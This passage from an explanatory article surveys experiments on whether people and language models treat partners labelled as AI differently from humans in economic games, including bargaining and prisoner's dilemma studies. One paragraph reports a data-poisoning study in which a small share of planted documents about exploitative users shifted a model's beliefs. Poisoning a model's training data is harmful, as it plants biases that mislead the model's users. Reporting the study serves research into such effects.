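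Two referees of Cox's paper raised other problems. One suggested that a sender might send less in the trust game to avoid feeling betrayed if the partner returned nothing. A model that had learned to associate betrayal with people more than with machines could then send more to an AI even if $r$ and $w$ were the same for both. The other argued that the two games might bring to mind different norms of fairness. This seems especially likely for language models, which tend to split money equally in dictator games.

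Researchers could instead have the model decide how much to return. The game ends with that decision, so the model doesn't need to predict what its partner will do. It may still return money to repay a generous act. Cox tested for this in people with a third game. They returned $4.94 on average when the sender had chosen the amount, but only $2.06 when the experimenter had set the same starting balances. If a model returned more to an AI than to a person even when neither had chosen to send anything, neither expectations nor gratitude would explain it.

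### Order, wording and null results

Task order can create a difference between labels. In the guessing game, Barak and Costa-Gomes found that students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. But the students always played against people first, so they may have guessed lower against the models partly because they had spent longer thinking about the game. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several other versions before the relevant game against people. In those sessions alone, the gap was 4.1 points instead of 6 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.153), although the smaller sample also made significance harder to reach.

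Running each game in a new conversation avoids this problem for language models. But if a prompt describes two partners or asks for both a forecast and a choice, researchers should randomize the order of the partners or questions.

In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, in random order. The opponents were described as a person, a rule-based AI and an LLM, but GPT-4 Turbo played all three. The descriptions still affected most measures of cooperation. Including a rule-based AI also helps show whether people respond to LLMs in particular or to machines in general.

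Tests of language models should also use several wordings for each label, as with the recipients in dictator games. A neutral label such as "Player B" would show whether the model treats the AI better than usual or the person worse. An irrelevant description, such as "a player from Ohio", would show how much any extra detail changes the answer.

If none of these labels makes a significant difference, there may be no favoritism, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. An *equivalence test* can help decide between these possibilities. The researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5 percent level, the 90 percent confidence interval must lie entirely within the chosen limits. Suppose they choose 50 cents out of $10. Neither an interval from −20 to 30 cents nor one from −20 to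 70 cents shows a significant difference, but the first shows that the labels are equivalent for the researchers' purposes, while the second is inconclusive.

### Bargaining with people labeled as AI

Giving the same kind of player both the "AI" and "human" labels rules out real differences in behavior as the reason the two are treated differently. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri) did this with 2,234 players, all of them human. Players labeled as AI offered less to opponents who were also labeled as AI, though they didn't know how others saw them. Because these players were human, their offers are evidence about how people treat AI partners, not how language models do.

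Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could finalize a split by agreeing on it for ten seconds. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round and lost all its value over two minutes, so players had a reason to agree quickly. Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels.

In groups with both labels, players labeled human earned £0.879 per round on average and those labeled AI earned £0.725, about 18 percent less. The gap was larger when only one player had the AI label (£0.223) than when two did (£0.117).

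#### Exclusion or worse terms

The AI-labeled players could have earned less because others left them out of agreements more often or because they received less when included. They were in the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for players labeled as human, and earned £0.873 on average in those rounds, compared with £0.996.

Godazgar and colleagues split the gap by multiplying the difference in each factor by the average of the other:

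$$\text{Inclusion: }(0.882-0.835)\times\frac{0.996+0.873}{2}\approx 0.044$$

$$\text{Terms: }(0.996-0.873)\times\frac{0.882+0.835}{2}\approx 0.106$$

The total is £0.150, with 29 percent due to inclusion and 71 percent due to terms. (It is slightly below the £0.154 above because it weights every round equally instead of every player.)

Ending exclusion could remove more than 29 percent of the gap, because a player who fears being left out may accept a worse deal, and the calculation would attribute that loss to the terms of the deal. But exclusion can't be the whole explanation, because AI-labeled players also earned less when all three players joined the agreement.

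#### What the experiment leaves open

The labels didn't depend on how anyone played, so actual differences in bargaining ability are unlikely to explain the gap. But players could still have expected the AI agents to accept less, even though the instructions said the agents had been trained on human gameplay. Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether the gap reflects such expectations, a lower moral standing for AI, or both.

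Ten rounds of play might not correct a mistaken expectation. If both opponents offer an AI-labeled player less, that player may do better to accept than to risk a round with no payment. The opponents then see the "AI" accept a low offer, which seems to confirm their expectation that it would. This could explain why there was little evidence that the gap changed over the rounds (p = 0.295). To prevent this, an experiment could tell everyone that each player will accept any offer of at least 4 points, and have the players follow that rule.

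The experiment included an indirect test of the two explanations. Half of the groups learned that they might be playing with autonomous AI agents, and the other half learned that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. A delegated AI acts for a person, so delegation should reduce the gap if people care less about AIs. Delegation should make less difference if people expect any AI to accept a low offer.

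The gap was £0.160 with autonomous agents and £0.148 with delegation. This looks more consistent with expectations about the partner than with favoritism, but the evidence is inconclusive. The statistical model estimated that delegation reduced the gap by £0.007, with a 90 percent confidence interval from a £0.072 reduction to a £0.057 increase. The interval extends just past the equivalence limit of £0.071 in either direction, so the equivalence test narrowly failed (p = 0.051), and delegation could still have reduced the gap by almost half.

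The result also depends on which earnings are used to calculate the limits. The researchers had planned to use 0.2 standard deviations, which is £0.071 if calculated from each player's average earnings. Earnings in individual rounds vary more, so using them widens the limits to £0.118, and the test passes easily (p = 0.002). But a reduction of £0.118 would remove almost three quarters of the gap, so passing that test wouldn't show that delegation makes no meaningful difference.

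### What models might learn from human behavior

People often cooperate less with a partner they believe is artificial, a pattern that *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls the machine penalty. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 468 results from 146 studies in which the artificial and human partners performed equally well. People were less generous to the artificial partners, for example sharing less in dictator games, with a medium to large difference on average. They also felt less guilt and acted less morally toward the artificial partners.

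However, Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in people's trust in AI and human partners, whether measured by behavior or ratings. A lower $w$ for AI could explain why people give it less despite trusting it about as much. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) describe an experiment by Karpus and colleagues (2021) that supports this explanation. People in such games expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human, yet cooperated less with it and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

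If a language model simply imitated people, we would expect it to treat AI partners worse than human ones. Xie and colleagues found a difference in that direction, with most models sending less to an LLM than to a person. But they used a trust game, and Zhou and colleagues found no clear difference in how people treat AI and human partners in that game, so imitation may not be the full explanation.

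A model that copied how people treat AI would treat AI partners worse than human ones, so a model that treated them better would need some other reason. It might have learned to associate AI with reliability, or developers might have trained it to cooperate with other agents. It could also be copying people's tendency to favor their own group, if it sees itself as an AI.

Text about a group can influence a model even if it makes up a small share of the training data. Kumar and colleagues mixed documents about exploitative AI users into ordinary web text. When these documents made up 1 percent of the training tokens, Qwen endorsed their claims about users 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent when trained on web text alone. The experiment continued training an existing model, so the same share might have a different effect on a model trained from scratch.

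#### Exceptions to the machine penalty

People don't always treat AI partners worse. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, found that the group's behavior, not partner labels, predicted cooperation when players saw only anonymous, combined results. Godazgar and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) in which LLM agents overcame the penalty against AI partners by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found a preference for AI that developed with experience.

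Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either GPT-5.2 or another person. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 85 percent of rounds, about 8 percentage points more than with a person. The difference was marginally significant and no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. Without chat, players cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether players who can't chat cooperate less with GPT-5.2 than with a person.

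High cooperation with GPT-5.2 also doesn't require any concern for its payoff. Each player earned 30 points per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. After every round, there was an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. GPT-5.2's play mostly resembled tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against that strategy, someone who always cooperates can expect

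$$\frac{30}{1-0.8}=150$$

points, while someone who always defects can expect

$$37+\frac{0.8\times 17}{1-0.8}=105$$

A selfish player who correctly predicted GPT-5.2's behavior would therefore cooperate. The human partners were less predictable, so the 8-point difference could come entirely from what players expected their partners to do.
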